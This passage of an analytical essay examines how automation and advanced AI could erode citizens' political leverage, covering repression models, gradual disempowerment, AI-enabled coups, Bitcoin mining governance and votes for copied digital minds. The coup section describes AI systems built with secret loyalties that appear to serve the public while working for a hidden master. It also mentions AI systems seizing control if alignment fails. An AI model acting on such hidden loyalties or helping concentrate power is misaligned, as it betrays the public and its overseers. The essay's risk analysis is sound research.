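The economist Daron Acemoglu and the political scientist James Robinson developed the best-known formal account of how leverage turns into votes. *Our Argument* (2006), a chapter of their book on the origins of dictatorship and democracy, simplifies society to a small elite and a large body of citizens who want different policies from the elite. It also distinguishes de jure from de facto power. De jure power is allocated by political institutions, such as the right to set taxes after winning an election. De facto power is what a group can get by force or disruption.

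Citizens of a dictatorship have no de jure power, but they occasionally have a lot of de facto power, usually during a war or an economic crisis, when it is easier to organise. An elite that faces a revolt could offer them money or better policies, but the offer is hard to believe because the elite has no reason to keep its word once the threat has passed. Giving citizens the vote is more credible because it lets them choose future policies themselves. The right to vote also tends to last, since parties and trade unions form around elections and will fight to keep them.

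The elite's other option is repression, which is expensive, kills people and may fail. Acemoglu and Robinson conclude that democracy arises when the elite's promises are not credible and repression is too expensive or destructive. When Earl Grey, the British prime minister, presented his electoral reform in 1831, he said, "The principle of my reform is, to prevent the necessity of revolution." Swedish reformers won the vote after mass demonstrations and a strike. In South Africa, by contrast, the white government used the army to hold off democracy for decades.

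This theory leaves out a good deal of history. Acemoglu and Robinson admit that they have less to say about how women won the vote, since women threatened revolution in few countries. In *Inequality and Regime Change* (2012), Stephan Haggard and Robert Kaufman checked the theory against transitions to democracy between 1980 and 2000, and found conflict over the distribution of wealth in just over half of them. If democracy also rests on habit, foreign pressure or belief in democracy itself, people could lose economic leverage without losing political rights. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that such beliefs exist but think material interests matter more.

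### When repression gets cheaper

*Democratization or Repression?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 1999) presents an earlier model with three types of elite. A tough elite can put down a revolt without losing anything, so it concedes nothing. A weak elite cannot put one down at all, so it has to share power fully. A flexible elite can put one down but loses something by doing so, and it compares that loss with what it would lose by making a concession. Automation could make a weak elite flexible or a flexible elite tough.

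An example with invented numbers shows how the choice could reverse. Suppose an elite has an income of 100 a year, and voters in a democracy would tax away 25, leaving 75. If the elite represses citizens instead, it spends 10 on soldiers and police and loses 15 to strikes, which also leaves 75. But there is a 10% chance that the troops refuse their orders and the elite loses everything, so its expected income under repression is 67.5, and it does better by sharing power.

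In general, an elite that cares only about its expected income will repress if

(1 − p) × (Y − S − L) > Y − T,

where Y is its income, S the cost of its security forces, L the output it loses to strikes, p the chance that the forces refuse, and T what a democracy would take in tax. Now let machines do most of the work and much of the policing.

| | Before automation | After automation |
|---|---|---|
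| Cost of security forces (S) | 10 | 5 |
| Output lost to strikes (L) | 15 | 3 |
| Chance that the forces refuse (p) | 10% | 1% |
| Expected income under repression | 67.5 | 91.1 |
| Income under democracy | 75 | 75 |

The elite now prefers repression by a wide margin, although its attitude to democracy has not changed. Cheaper security forces alone raise the value of repression to 72, and more obedient ones alone raise it to about 74, so in both cases the elite still shares power. A lower cost of strikes alone raises it to 78.3, and the elite chooses repression. In this example, automating offices and factories is enough to reverse the decision, even if every soldier is still human and just as likely to refuse orders. Different numbers would give a different result, but watching only for robot armies would be a mistake.

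Automation would affect the citizens' side of the calculation too. Acemoglu (2019), in *Institutional Change and Democratization*, a set of lecture slides, derives a simple condition for when a revolt is worthwhile. If the elite takes a share θ of all income and a revolt would destroy a share μ of the economy, citizens gain from revolting when

θ > μ.

Suppose a revolt would destroy half the economy and leave citizens with the rest. If the elite takes 40% of income, citizens have 60% and would lose by revolting. If automation raises the elite's share to 70%, citizens have 30% and would gain by revolting. Automation could therefore give people more reason to revolt, while also making a revolt less likely to succeed. Acemoglu's model assumes that the threat of revolt comes and goes, and that the elite redistributes nothing when there is no threat. If machines could stop any uprising, the threat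 would never return, and the elite in this model would never redistribute again.

A very rich elite might still be generous. Suppose automation multiplied its income by ten, to 1,000, and a payment of 25 were enough to keep everyone quiet. Paying would leave the elite with 975. Repression, at the lower costs in the table but with a 2% risk of losing everything, would leave it with about 972 on average. If the elite paid, people would have money, but the elite could stop paying them as soon as it felt safe.

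The kind of wealth an elite owns also affects how readily it uses force. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that landowners have been readier to use it than industrialists, partly because unrest does more damage to businesses that rely on cooperation at work. Data centres need few workers for their size, so by that reasoning their owners' interests would be closer to a landowner's than to those of a manufacturer with many employees.

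### Losing leverage gradually

Kulveit and colleagues describe a process in which nobody has to make the decision that the elite makes in the model. Companies hand work to AI because their competitors have, and governments do so because AI is cheaper than officials or because a rival state is ahead. As the share of income that goes to workers falls, the state collects more of its revenue from AI businesses and has less reason to invest in people's education and health. Legislators start to ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to draft them and eventually what the existing law is. Citizens still vote, and may live well, but fewer and fewer decisions depend on them.

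Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In their more extreme scenario, absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks rich, because AI businesses outbid them for land and energy. They say that no one has a concrete, plausible plan to stop the process, and that making each AI system obey its designers would not be enough.

The main historical comparison is with rentier states, which live on outside income such as oil revenue. A government that doesn't need to tax its people can ignore them, and it can use the money to keep the army and other powerful groups loyal. The Saudi monarchy fits this description, but even it evidently thought it had to buy its people's consent. During the Arab uprisings of 2011, it announced about $130 billion of spending on housing, jobs and benefits, though it did not offer an elected parliament.

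Norway found a great deal of oil in 1969 and is still one of the most democratic countries in the world. It was already a democracy then, which suggests that existing institutions can survive a change in where a government gets its money. Researchers disagree about how common this is. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over many decades in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) and found no general tendency for oil and minerals to produce dictatorship. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Michael Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that oil began to hinder democracy after governments took over their oil industries in the 1970s and kept far more of the profits.

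Norway's example is encouraging for established democracies, but it tests only part of the argument. Norway still taxes its workers heavily and needs them in its hospitals, ministries and armed forces. Oil replaces one of the four things rulers need from citizens, whereas advanced AI might replace all of them. No country has been in that position, so the record of oil states doesn't show how a democracy would cope.

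A government could respond to automation by taxing AI companies and sharing out the proceeds. Kulveit and colleagues point out that this would protect people's incomes but weaken their political position in one respect. Citizens living on state payments would rely entirely on the goodwill of a government that needed their taxes less and so had less reason to treat them well.

*Gradual Disempowerment* describes mechanisms but gives no probabilities, and it is hard to say what observation would refute it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises this and similar scenarios, and notes that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stalled while people were still essential to armies or public services, they would keep some leverage. 80,000 Hours lists forces that work against disempowerment. For example, competition between AI companies could give most people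 access to very capable systems, and AI could make governments more transparent or direct democracy more practical.

### Losing it suddenly

A small group might take power without waiting for AI to replace workers one job at a time. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that AI could let such a group, or even one person, seize control of a state, including an established democracy. Like the leverage argument, theirs starts from the premise that even dictators rely on others to keep them in power. Until now, anyone planning a coup has had to recruit supporters who might refuse, leak the plan or change sides.

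Davidson and colleagues see three ways advanced AI could remove this obstacle. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal to them personally. The people who build AI systems could give them secret loyalties, so that the systems appear to serve the public while working for someone else. A few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to gain a decisive advantage. After a coup, strikes and civil disobedience might achieve little, because the new rulers could use AI to do the strikers' work. They could also replace their own supporters, whom earlier dictators had to keep happy.

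None of this has happened, and Davidson and colleagues are writing about AI that surpasses the best human experts at tasks such as strategic planning and weapons development. 80,000 Hours notes that coups almost never happen in mature democracies. But the plotters in every failed or abandoned coup in that record needed human help, so the record is less reassuring if AI could replace that help.

The sudden and gradual versions can also reinforce each other. A government that has automated its administration to save money has fewer officials who could obstruct an illegal order. Years of gradual disempowerment would make it easier for a group to take power, even if nobody intended that result.

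### A 23% chance?

In November 2026, Forethought, the research organisation behind the report on coups, published an estimate by the pseudonymous author nonplus. *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026) gives a probability of about 23% that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future.

This figure assumes that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, arrives this century. It also assumes that somebody solves the alignment problem, so that AI systems reliably do what the people in control of them intend. Someone who thinks there is an even chance that both assumptions hold would scale the figure down to about 12%, and would need a separate estimate for worlds in which either fails. For example, AI systems might take control themselves if alignment fails.

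The 23% estimate combines nonplus's gut estimates with a simple model, whose inputs were more detailed gut estimates. Such a model can keep someone's opinions consistent, but it can't add evidence. The ranges around the figures are wide, as nonplus says. The 23% is best read as one informed person's opinion that the danger is far from negligible, and I would not treat it as distinguishable from 10% or 40%.

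In nonplus's estimate, most of the risk involves a head of government. The two largest routes are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI, and an elected leader who teams up with a leading AI company. Routes that involve only the leader of a company add up to about 8%, mainly because a national government can notice the company's growing power and is strong enough to intervene. If this is right, people who worry only about technology billionaires are overlooking most of the risk.

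### Who could stop it?

Owning data centres does not by itself give someone control of a country's courts or army. Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Compute-Sovereignty Capture*, argue that different parties can hold legal authority over computing infrastructure, ownership of the hardware and working control of it, although they do not show that any political outcome follows. This separation could also harm a government, which might keep every legal power over the machines but become unable to use them.

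Governments have powerful ways to stop a company, such as arresting its executives, seizing its buildings and cutting off its electricity. Steckler (2026) argues in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* that seizing hard power is much more difficult than many people in AI safety suggest. He is writing about rogue AI, but a company leader without an army would face some of the same difficulties. A president or prime minister would face fewer, because they would already have legal command of the armed forces.

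In *Could a company overpower nations?*, Cotra (2026) doubts that governments will keep this advantage. She expects every country's military to eventually depend wholly on AI, because other countries' militaries will use it too. A state would then hesitate to shut down the company whose systems defend it. The top few AI companies are now within months of each other in capability, so a government could turn to a competitor. But Cotra worries about what happens if AI that improves AI gives one company a long lead.

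A government that can stop a company may choose not to. On 29 September 2026, executives of the largest AI companies and President Trump signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House. Görgen (2026) reports in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* that the commitment leaves audits to the companies' own boards and gives no public authority the power to receive reports or impose sanctions. These terms weaken any forecast that relies on the government's willingness to use its control over the companies, though they don't show that it has lost that control.

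Perhaps citizens could replace their lost wages with income from capital. If everyone owned a share of the machines, the public would own AI and nobody would need to work for a living. Ownership is far from that now. *Fourteen to One* (Herbst, 2026) cites a comparison by the financier Steven Rattner from the day Anthropic's shares began trading. About 5,300 founders and employees held shares worth $433 billion, while the poorest third of American households, some 45 million, had a combined net worth of $432 billion. The averages were about $82 million per person at the company and $9,600 per household. The comparison exaggerates a little, because debts lower poor households' net worth and the share price was from a single day.

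Wider ownership would help, but it would not fully restore the power workers had. A worker can strike without anyone's permission, while a shareholder's income depends on courts and police to enforce her claim against the people running the company. She would still be more secure than someone living on a state benefit, since a legislature can usually cut a benefit more easily than it can confiscate shares. But if the state no longer needed her at all, that difference might be small.

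The strongest protection may come from people who are already powerful. 80,000 Hours points out that nearly all generals, judges, legislators and rival companies would lose out if fewer than 25 people controlled everything. They have good reason to prevent this as long as they can see it coming and act together.

### When would a government lose its right to rule?

A government can remain legitimate when its citizens lose their leverage, because legitimacy is a right to rule and leverage is a kind of power. Pensioners, for example, could not bring a modern economy to a halt, but this does not make a democracy that treats them as full citizens less legitimate. Legitimacy depends on whether people who have lost the power to disrupt still have some other way to control the government.

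On the gradual path, a government with fair elections meets the procedural standard as long as the winners make the decisions. It stops meeting that standard when politicians merely approve advice they cannot assess, because voters no longer choose who decides. A republican would say legitimacy is lost earlier, when the government could cancel the next election and nobody could force it to reconsider, even if it has no intention of doing so. Someone who judges governments by results might see no loss of legitimacy until services got worse, and by then voters could have no way to restore them.

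Citizens might not notice when either point passes. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Rose Hadshar described a future in which elections continue and people go along with the system because they are getting rich, while a handful of oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment. Such a government would have a lot of perceived legitimacy, but it would have lost its normative legitimacy on any view that requires citizens to control their rulers.

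The loss of legitimacy is easier to date in a coup. By procedural standards, the new rulers lack legitimacy from the moment they seize power. An elected leader who takes part loses it too, because an election grants office only for a fixed term and under the law. Republicans would again date the loss earlier, to when the armed forces come to obey a person instead of the law, even if that person never gives an illegal order. The earlier date is more useful in practice because courts and legislatures could still act at that point.

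If a foreign autocracy gained control through superior AI, it would have no right to rule the people of other countries at any stage. Those countries' governments might stay in office, with their constitutions intact. But once they could no longer refuse the autocracy's demands, their citizens would be electing people who no longer made the decisions.

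## What happened when votes were allotted by computing power?

Bitcoin is the best-known system in which computing power brings formal influence. It is a digital currency that has run since January 2009 without a bank or government in charge. Thousands of computers keep copies of its ledger, which lists every bitcoin payment. Someone has to decide which new payments to add and in what order, because otherwise a buyer could send the same coin to two sellers. The people who contribute computing power make that decision, and those who contribute more have more influence over it.

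Bitcoin offers evidence about what happens when votes are allotted by computing power, because its users have fought over its rules for years with billions of dollars at stake. It is an imperfect comparison to a government, since it is a currency and nobody has to use it.

### One processor, one vote

People called miners add payments to the ledger. A miner gathers recent payments into a batch, called a block, and races other miners to solve a puzzle that can only be solved by trial and error. The miner's machine puts a number in the block, runs the block through a fixed scrambling formula and checks whether the result is low enough. If it isn't, the machine tries another number. Finding a solution takes an enormous number of guesses, but anyone can check a solution in a single step. The winner adds the block to the ledger and receives some new bitcoins plus the fees on the payments. Every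 2,016 blocks, the software adjusts the difficulty so that a new block appears about every ten minutes, however many machines are competing.

Each block refers to the one before, so altering an old payment would mean redoing the work for that block and all the later ones. When two versions of the chain compete, miners choose one by adding blocks to it, and people normally accept the version with the most work in it. Nakamoto, Bitcoin's pseudonymous inventor, wrote in *Bitcoin* (2008) that this system, called proof of work, is "essentially one-CPU-one-vote" (a CPU is a computer's main processor).

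Nakamoto wanted to stop one person from posing as many. If every internet address had a vote, someone who could get many addresses would win. Names are just as easy to get, as the disputed letters about gas heaters in Los Angeles suggest. Computation costs money, so anyone who wants the votes of a thousand miners has to pay for the machines and electricity of a thousand miners. Dividing the same machines among a thousand invented names adds no votes. The scheme works without identifying the miners, whereas one vote per person would require proof that each participant is a separate human.

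It never promised equality between people. Someone with ten computers had ten votes from the start.

### What a share of the computing power is worth

Every guess is equally likely to succeed, so a miner's chance of adding the next block equals its share of all the computation. Bitcoin's design therefore sets r to 1 in Tullock's formula for contests.

Control of the ledger works differently. Suppose an attacker pays a seller, receives the goods, and then tries to build a longer chain in which the payment never happened. The attacker has a share q of the computing power and honest miners have the rest, p. Let a be the chance that an attacker who is one block behind ever catches up. With probability q the attacker finds the next block and draws level. With probability p the honest miners find it, which leaves the attacker two blocks behind and needing to make up one block twice, with probability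 a². So

a = q + p × a².

The solutions are a = 1 and a = q/p. When q is smaller than p, the answer is q/p, and the chance of catching up from z blocks behind is

(q / p)ᶻ.

When q is at least as large as p, the attacker is certain to catch up eventually. Sellers of expensive goods often wait for six blocks, and the table gives an attacker's chances of catching up from that far behind.

| Attacker's share of computing power | Chance of catching up from six blocks behind |
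|---|---|
| 10% | 0.000002 |
| 20% | 0.0002 |
| 30% | 0.006 |
| 40% | 0.088 |
| 45% | 0.30 |
| 50% or more | 1 |

An attacker who secretly starts mining at the moment of payment does better. With 40% of the computing power, such an attacker finds about four blocks in the time the honest miners take to find six. In *Bitcoin Mining Centralization in 2025*, the pseudonymous developer b10c (2025) estimates that a miner with 40% of the computing power has about a 50% chance of outpacing everyone else over six blocks.

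A miner with 40% of the computing power adds about 40% of the blocks, but one with 51% can add all of them by ignoring everybody else's. It could also refuse to record a particular person's payments, a power that republican theorists would call domination. But it couldn't spend other people's coins or create extra ones for itself, because the computers that check new blocks would reject any block that did either.

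### How the votes became concentrated

In the early years people mined Bitcoin on home computers. *Does Bitcoin Have a Mining Monopoly Problem?* (Roberts, 2017) describes how professional groups with specialised chips emerged as the price climbed towards $100 in 2013. These chips can do nothing except guess at the puzzle. A recent mining machine makes about 200 trillion guesses a second, more than a million laptops combined, so a home computer now has practically no voting power.

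Even the owner of such a machine is unlikely to win a reward alone. According to Hashrate Index's *Bitcoin Mining Pools Comparison*, miners together made about 960 billion billion guesses a second in early October 2026. One machine makes about one in 4.8 million of those guesses, so with a block every ten minutes, its owner would wait an average of 91 years for a reward.

Most miners therefore join pools. Ferreira, Li and Nikolowa (2019) explain in *Corporate Capture of Blockchain Governance* that a mining pool is a private firm that sells a kind of insurance. Miners direct their machines' work to the pool, and under the usual contract it keeps a fee and pays them a steady income whether or not it wins the next block. Miners keep their hardware, but the pool's managers decide which blocks the machines work on and so control the miners' votes.

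The largest pool, Foundry, had 26.6% of the computing power in early October 2026. AntPool had 21.0%, F2Pool 16.4% and ViaBTC 9.8%, so any majority needed at least three pools. These figures come from about a week of blocks and could be off by one or two percentage points. They may also understate the concentration, because b10c found signs that several smaller pools were passing on AntPool's work under their own names. If the pools b10c suspected in 2025 still do this, AntPool controls about 32%. When those pools are counted as part of AntPool, the top six pools produced more than 95% of blocks in early 2025, compared with less than 65% in May 2017, when mining was least concentrated.

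Pools have a weaker hold on this power than owners would, since miners can switch pools within minutes. Governments can also shift this power. Chinese pools dominated the industry for more than a decade, until a government crackdown in 2021 created an opportunity for Foundry, an American company (Fortune, 2026).

### How a chip maker could capture the vote

Ferreira and colleagues built a model to show how one company might come to control decisions about the rules. In the model, pools vote between two sets of rules. One suits users and raises the price of the coin, while the other makes mining chips cheaper to produce. The set backed by more than half of the computing power takes effect.

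A company that sells chips and also runs a mining pool has a reason to charge lower pool fees than its competitors. Low fees attract more miners, who buy chips. A rival that only runs a pool has no income from chip sales, so it charges more and ends up smaller. The chip maker's pool then has most of the votes, and the company can choose the rules that suit its factories.

The company could instead raise its fees and let the rival have the majority, because miners would then expect rules that suit users, and a higher coin price would increase sales. It prefers to keep control when

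G + V × m₁ ≥ (V + D) × m₀.

V is the price of a coin under the chip maker's rules, D is the extra value a coin would have under the users' rules, and G is what the chip maker saves on production. The chip maker makes a profit of m₁ coins if it keeps the majority and m₀ coins if it gives the majority up.

Suppose that m₁ is 11 coins, m₀ is 10, G is $5,000 and D is $2,000. With coins at $10,000, control is worth $115,000 and giving it up is worth $120,000, so the company gives it up. With coins at $40,000, control is worth $445,000 and giving it up is worth $420,000, so the company keeps it. The rival could prevent this by cutting its own fees, but that also costs more when coins are expensive. Individual miners don't prevent it, because each is too small to change the vote and so picks the pool with the best terms. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the more successful a currency is, the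 more easily a large company can capture it.

That conclusion depends on D staying fixed while the price rises. If bad rules cost users a constant percentage of a coin's value, D in the example would be $8,000 at the higher price. Giving up control would then be worth $480,000, and the company would still prefer to give it up.

Ferreira and colleagues' evidence concerns Bitmain, a Chinese company that had about 74.5% of the market for mining chips, according to its 2018 prospectus. From October 2016 until at least early 2021, pools that Bitmain owned or worked with had 30% or more of Bitcoin's computing power. In March 2021, all but one of the largest pools had a known link to Bitmain, though some links were only business partnerships. Bitmain still owned AntPool in 2026, according to Hashrate Index's *Top 10 Bitcoin Mining Pools for 2026*. The conditions for capture were therefore present,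 but they don't show whether Bitmain could impose its choice of rules. A dispute in 2017 came close to testing that.

### The dispute over block size

Bitcoin's blocks were limited to one megabyte, enough for roughly 2,000 payments. By 2017 they were often full, so payments were slow and fees were rising. One faction wanted bigger blocks to keep payments cheap. The other feared that a bigger ledger would be too expensive to store and check for ordinary users, who would then have to trust large companies.

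Bitcoin's main developers proposed Segregated Witness, or SegWit, which rearranged the data so that more payments would fit in each block without directly raising the size limit. Miners could show support by putting a marker in the blocks they made, and SegWit needed the marker in 95% of blocks over about two weeks. In May and early June 2017, only about 30% of blocks carried it, according to Learn Bitcoin's *BIP 148 (UASF)*.

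Some of the missing support for SegWit may have been due to its effect on mining chips. In his 2026 essay *Reflections Upon Bitcoin's Block Size Debate*, Lopp, an engineer who had been on both sides, says SegWit threatened a hidden technique that could make Bitmain's machines more efficient. Bitmain denied using the technique on the real network. If Lopp is right, this is the conflict of interest in the model, where a manufacturer opposes rules that would make its equipment less profitable.

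Users who wanted SegWit had no votes, so they threatened to refuse the miners' blocks. *BIP 148* (Fry, 2017), published in March, proposed that computers running the new software reject any block without the marker, starting on 1 August. Miners pay for electricity and need somebody to buy the coins they earn. If exchanges and merchants didn't recognise a block, its coins would be worthless to them, however much computing had gone into it.

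In May, more than 50 companies announced a compromise that became known as the New York Agreement. They said they had the support of 83% of mining power, according to CoinDesk's *Bitcoin's New Scaling 'Agreement'*. Miners would activate SegWit at a lower threshold of 80%, and the block limit would double a few months later. Most miners backed this package, called SegWit2x.

The miners backed SegWit in July, as agreed, about a week before the users' deadline, and it took effect on 24 August. Some supporters of bigger blocks, including Bitmain, had already broken away on 1 August to start a separate currency, Bitcoin Cash. Many users and developers refused to accept the second half of the deal, which was to double the block size limit. The organisers called off the increase on 8 November, about a week before it was due. Bitcoin Institute's *SegWit2x cancelled three days before activation* (2017)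 reproduces their statement, in which they said that going ahead "could divide the community and be a setback to Bitcoin's growth". The signatories included Bitmain's co-founder Jihan Wu.

Four days later, Bitcoin Cash briefly had more computing power than Bitcoin. Morris (2017), in *Bitcoin Is in Wild Upheaval After The Cancellation of the Segwit2x Fork*, noted that Bitcoin was still worth more than four times as much in total. Bitcoin Cash crashed the next day. Having most of the computing power that weekend did not make people who bought and sold coins regard it as Bitcoin.

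### Do miners or users rule?

People who think miners govern Bitcoin can cite Nakamoto, who wrote that miners "vote with their CPU power" and that "any needed rules and incentives can be enforced with this consensus mechanism". Miners also decide which payments enter the ledger, and they delayed the SegWit upgrade for months by withholding their support.

Bitcoin Wiki's *Bitcoin is not ruled by miners* argues that Nakamoto's votes settle only the order of payments. The software that users choose to run sets the rules, and it rejects any block that breaks them, even if every miner supports it. If miners abused this power, users could change the puzzle that miners solve and make all the specialised chips useless. The page acknowledges that this holds only if most of the Bitcoin economy checks blocks for itself. If people left the checking to a few large services, those services would control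 Bitcoin.

SegWit's adoption doesn't settle the matter. Miners may have given in to the users' threat, or they may have supported SegWit in return for the bigger blocks promised in the New York Agreement. The collapse of SegWit2x is better evidence of the users' power. Over 80% of miners had signalled support for it, according to Bitcoin Wiki's *SegWit2x*, and Ferreira and colleagues put the figure at 100%. In their model, that would have been enough to win. Signalling costs nothing, though, and a miner who supported the change in June might not have been willing to lose money on it in November. On one exchange, traders could buy claims on the two possible currencies in advance, and they valued the miners' version far below the other.

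Users never voted on the change, so it is hard to know how many opposed it. Lopp compares two books by people who took part. Jonathan Bier's *The Blocksize War* tells the story as a victory for ordinary users over miners and companies. In *Hijacking Bitcoin*, Roger Ver and Steve Patterson say a small group of insiders captured the project, partly by censoring the forums where users formed their opinions. Lopp doubts that the censorship could have had this effect, since people could argue freely on Twitter and elsewhere. But if Ver and Patterson are even partly right, the power that defeated the miners belonged to developers and moderators as much as to users.

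Another group of users tried the same threat in 2026 and failed. Their proposal, BIP-110, would have limited the images and other non-financial data that people store in Bitcoin's ledger. From 8 August their computers rejected every block whose miner hadn't signalled support. The Defiant's *BIP-110 Bitcoin Fork Stalls at Two Blocks as Its Only Miner Quits* reports that miners had signalled support in only 51 of the previous 2,016 blocks, about 2.5%, and that all 51 came from one pool. The group's separate chain gained two blocks and stopped, while the main Bitcoin chain continued with no visible effect on Bitcoin's price. Two days later, 3,125 of the 27,046 computers in one count of the network were still stuck on the group's chain.

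That is about 12% of the computers, far more than the rebels' share of mining. But a count of computers is a poor measure of support, because one person can cheaply run hundreds of them. Proof of work was meant to solve this problem. The developer Peter Todd thought the threat could have succeeded with broad backing from "economic actors", and that only "a small and poor minority" had wanted it. Luke Dashjr, a leading supporter, blamed the miners. In *Draft BIP*, he calls the majority's blocks invalid and sets out a different puzzle for the rebels' chain that existing mining chips cannot solve.

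The 2026 failure fits both readings, since the rebels had neither miners' support nor economic backing. SegWit2x is the only one of these disputes in which most miners seem to have disagreed with most of the Bitcoin economy, and the miners lost. It also happened in the year when mining was least concentrated. Users probably have the final say on the rules when enough of them care, but one case is weak evidence.

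The word "users" can also mislead, because the users who served as a check on unequal computing power were themselves unequal in wealth. Bitcoin Wiki's *Economic majority* says the power to change the rules rests with those who accept bitcoins in exchange for value. An exchange that handles billions of dollars counts for more than a person with $50 in bitcoin.

### Leaving a ledger and leaving a country

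People whom an organisation treats badly can complain or vote, which the economist Albert Hirschman called voice, or leave, which he called exit. Miners had most of the formal voice in Bitcoin, but the threat that others would exit limited how they could use it.

Exit worked partly because people gave up little by leaving. When Bitcoin Cash split off, anyone who owned ten bitcoins kept them and also got ten units of Bitcoin Cash, and could sell whichever they liked less. People can't copy a country in this way and keep a house in both versions. The 2026 rebels found that even a copied ledger is of little use to those who leave alone, because money is worth having only if other people accept it.

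Citizens who want to leave a state may have to give up a home, a job and often a language, and another state has to let them in. Hume used this point against the idea that people consent to a government by staying. He compared a poor peasant to a man carried aboard a ship in his sleep, who could escape the captain only by jumping into the sea.

Bitcoin's survival is weak evidence that a state could legitimately allot votes by computing power. People who buy bitcoins choose a system that they know weights votes this way, much as investors choose a company that gives larger shareholders more votes. By Locke's standard of consent, Bitcoin has a better claim to authority over its users than most states have over their citizens. A state that adopted a similar rule, whether it gave votes to machines or gave faster digital minds more votes, would impose it on people who had never agreed to it and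 could not easily leave.

In national politics, the ability to leave may even strengthen those with the most computing power. A company choosing where to build a data centre can compare the laws of a dozen countries and tell each government what the others have offered. Most people who would live under those laws cannot choose between countries in this way.

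## What becomes of one person, one vote when minds can be copied or sped up?

Bitcoin allocates votes by computing power because its inventor saw no reliable way to count people online. Elections count people, and this works partly because nobody can create new voters quickly. Parents who want an extra vote for their party must wait about 18 years, and their child may support a different party. People also live at the same speed, so a four-year term lasts four years for every voter.

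Anyone with spare hardware could quickly copy a digital mind, including its memories and opinions. Anyone with a lot of hardware could also run one faster, so that it experienced a month in a day. No electoral office has yet had to count such a mind's vote, so arguments about how to count it rest on arithmetic and analogy.

The economist Robin Hanson (2016) describes a society of copied and sped-up minds in unusual detail in *The Age of Em*. He assumes that engineers will one day scan a human brain and run a model with the same connections on a computer. He calls this emulation an "em". A kilo-em runs at a thousand times human speed, and a milli-em at a thousandth. In his forecast, most ems are temporary copies that end after a short task, and most wages go to the copies of about a thousand unusually productive people.

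### Should a digital mind have a vote at all?

*AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) uses an imaginary AI called Emma, whose mind is much like an ordinary adult's, to make the case for giving such an AI a vote. Emma lives under laws and social rules but has no say in them. The company that made her won't let her develop political views, in case they anger its users. Most people would think that a human in this position had been wronged, and the paper finds it plausible that Emma has been too.

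Democratic theorists mostly argue that people belong in an electorate either because its decisions affect them or because they have to obey its laws. Decisions also affect rivers and viruses, so the first reason needs a limit, which is usually consciousness. An AI that felt nothing would have no claim on that basis, however intelligent it was. The second reason depends on what obeying a law involves. If legal personhood is enough, a legislature could qualify a chatbot by passing a statute. If voters must be able to judge whether the law deserves their obedience, an AI would have to make moral judgements of its own, and philosophers disagree about whether one could.

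The right test may be a mind's abilities rather than its consciousness. In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) start from Rawls's view that full members of society need a sense of justice and the ability to form, revise and pursue an idea of a good life. They argue that neither requires feelings. People with a sense of justice, for example, stick to fair terms even when cheating would benefit them, and researchers could test an AI for this by putting it in the majority in some simulated votes and in the minority in others. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar don't think any current system has both abilities, and they expect one to have them only if somebody deliberately builds it that way. They also doubt that something lasting a few minutes could be a person, because Rawls had in mind abilities that people exercise over a whole life. This requirement would exclude most of Hanson's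 temporary copies.

One reader, commenting on *Different Strokes for Different Folks...er, Persons*, an essay about Howells-Whitaker and Lazar's paper, saw no point in giving a vote to a being that cannot feel, since it would not mind going without one. Their example of an artist who cares about the work and not at all about being happy partly answers this objection, because a bad law could still frustrate that person's aims. But the artist can feel, and it is less clear that the aims of a being that has never been able to feel would matter in the same way.

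*Artificial Minds, Human Disagreement* (2026) expects deep disagreement over which AI systems are conscious, because some people will form emotional bonds with them while others find the idea of AI consciousness absurd. It recommends continuing public deliberation. An election could not settle the matter fairly, since the result might depend on whether the AI systems took part. Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 already passed laws against treating AI as a legal person, and *Different Strokes for Different Folks...er, Persons* reports that legislators in a dozen states have introduced similar bills.

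The rest of the argument depends on the assumption that at least some digital minds would have as good a claim to a vote as a human. This assumption is easiest to accept for an emulation of someone who used to vote.

### A majority that somebody can manufacture

If digital minds have equal votes, whoever can create the most of them can win elections. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) point out that digital minds could soon form an enormous majority, and that democratic principles would entitle this majority to control the government, including benefits and property law. Starting from a single mind, a population that doubled every week would reach 67 million after 26 weeks, enough to outvote a country's 50 million human voters. Somebody would have to pay for the hardware, but might be willing to do so for a majority in parliament.

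Identity checks would not solve the problem of copied minds, because a thousand copies really are a thousand minds and would all pass even a perfect check. *personhood for digital minds is good*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the danger as a Sybil attack, the usual term for one actor posing as many. That term understates the problem, since a Sybil attacker only invents false identities. The post supports legal personhood for digital minds and suggests that AI voters might even improve policy because they know more than the typical voter. But it finds the case for giving them votes unclear, because nobody has the tools to deal with copied minds.

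A secret ballot would do little to stop someone from copying minds to gain votes, because they could ask one copy how it intended to vote before making a million more. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, conclude that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, a society must either modify the principle of one person, one vote or regulate the creation of minds.

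Shulman and Bostrom's two principles of non-discrimination conflict with the easy solution of letting only humans vote. According to the first principle, beings with the same abilities and the same conscious experience have the same moral status whether they run on neurons or silicon. According to the second, it also doesn't matter whether they were born or manufactured. An emulation with a human voter's abilities and conscious experience would therefore have the same moral status as that voter.

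These principles protect less than their names suggest. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* notes that someone who thinks only biological neurons can produce consciousness could accept the first principle and still deny that digital minds have interests. Bostrom and Shulman also say equal moral status does not always require equal treatment.

Shulman and Bostrom decide when unequal treatment is acceptable by asking whether we would accept the same rule for humans with the same powers. Suppose people could pour garden debris into a machine and get a baby every few minutes. Societies would surely limit how many babies each person could make, if only because the welfare system would otherwise go bankrupt. And if people could duplicate themselves, constitutions would change to stop elections from going to whoever could afford the most "voting-clones".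 One possible change would make creators share their voting power with their copies.

### Three ways to count the same machines

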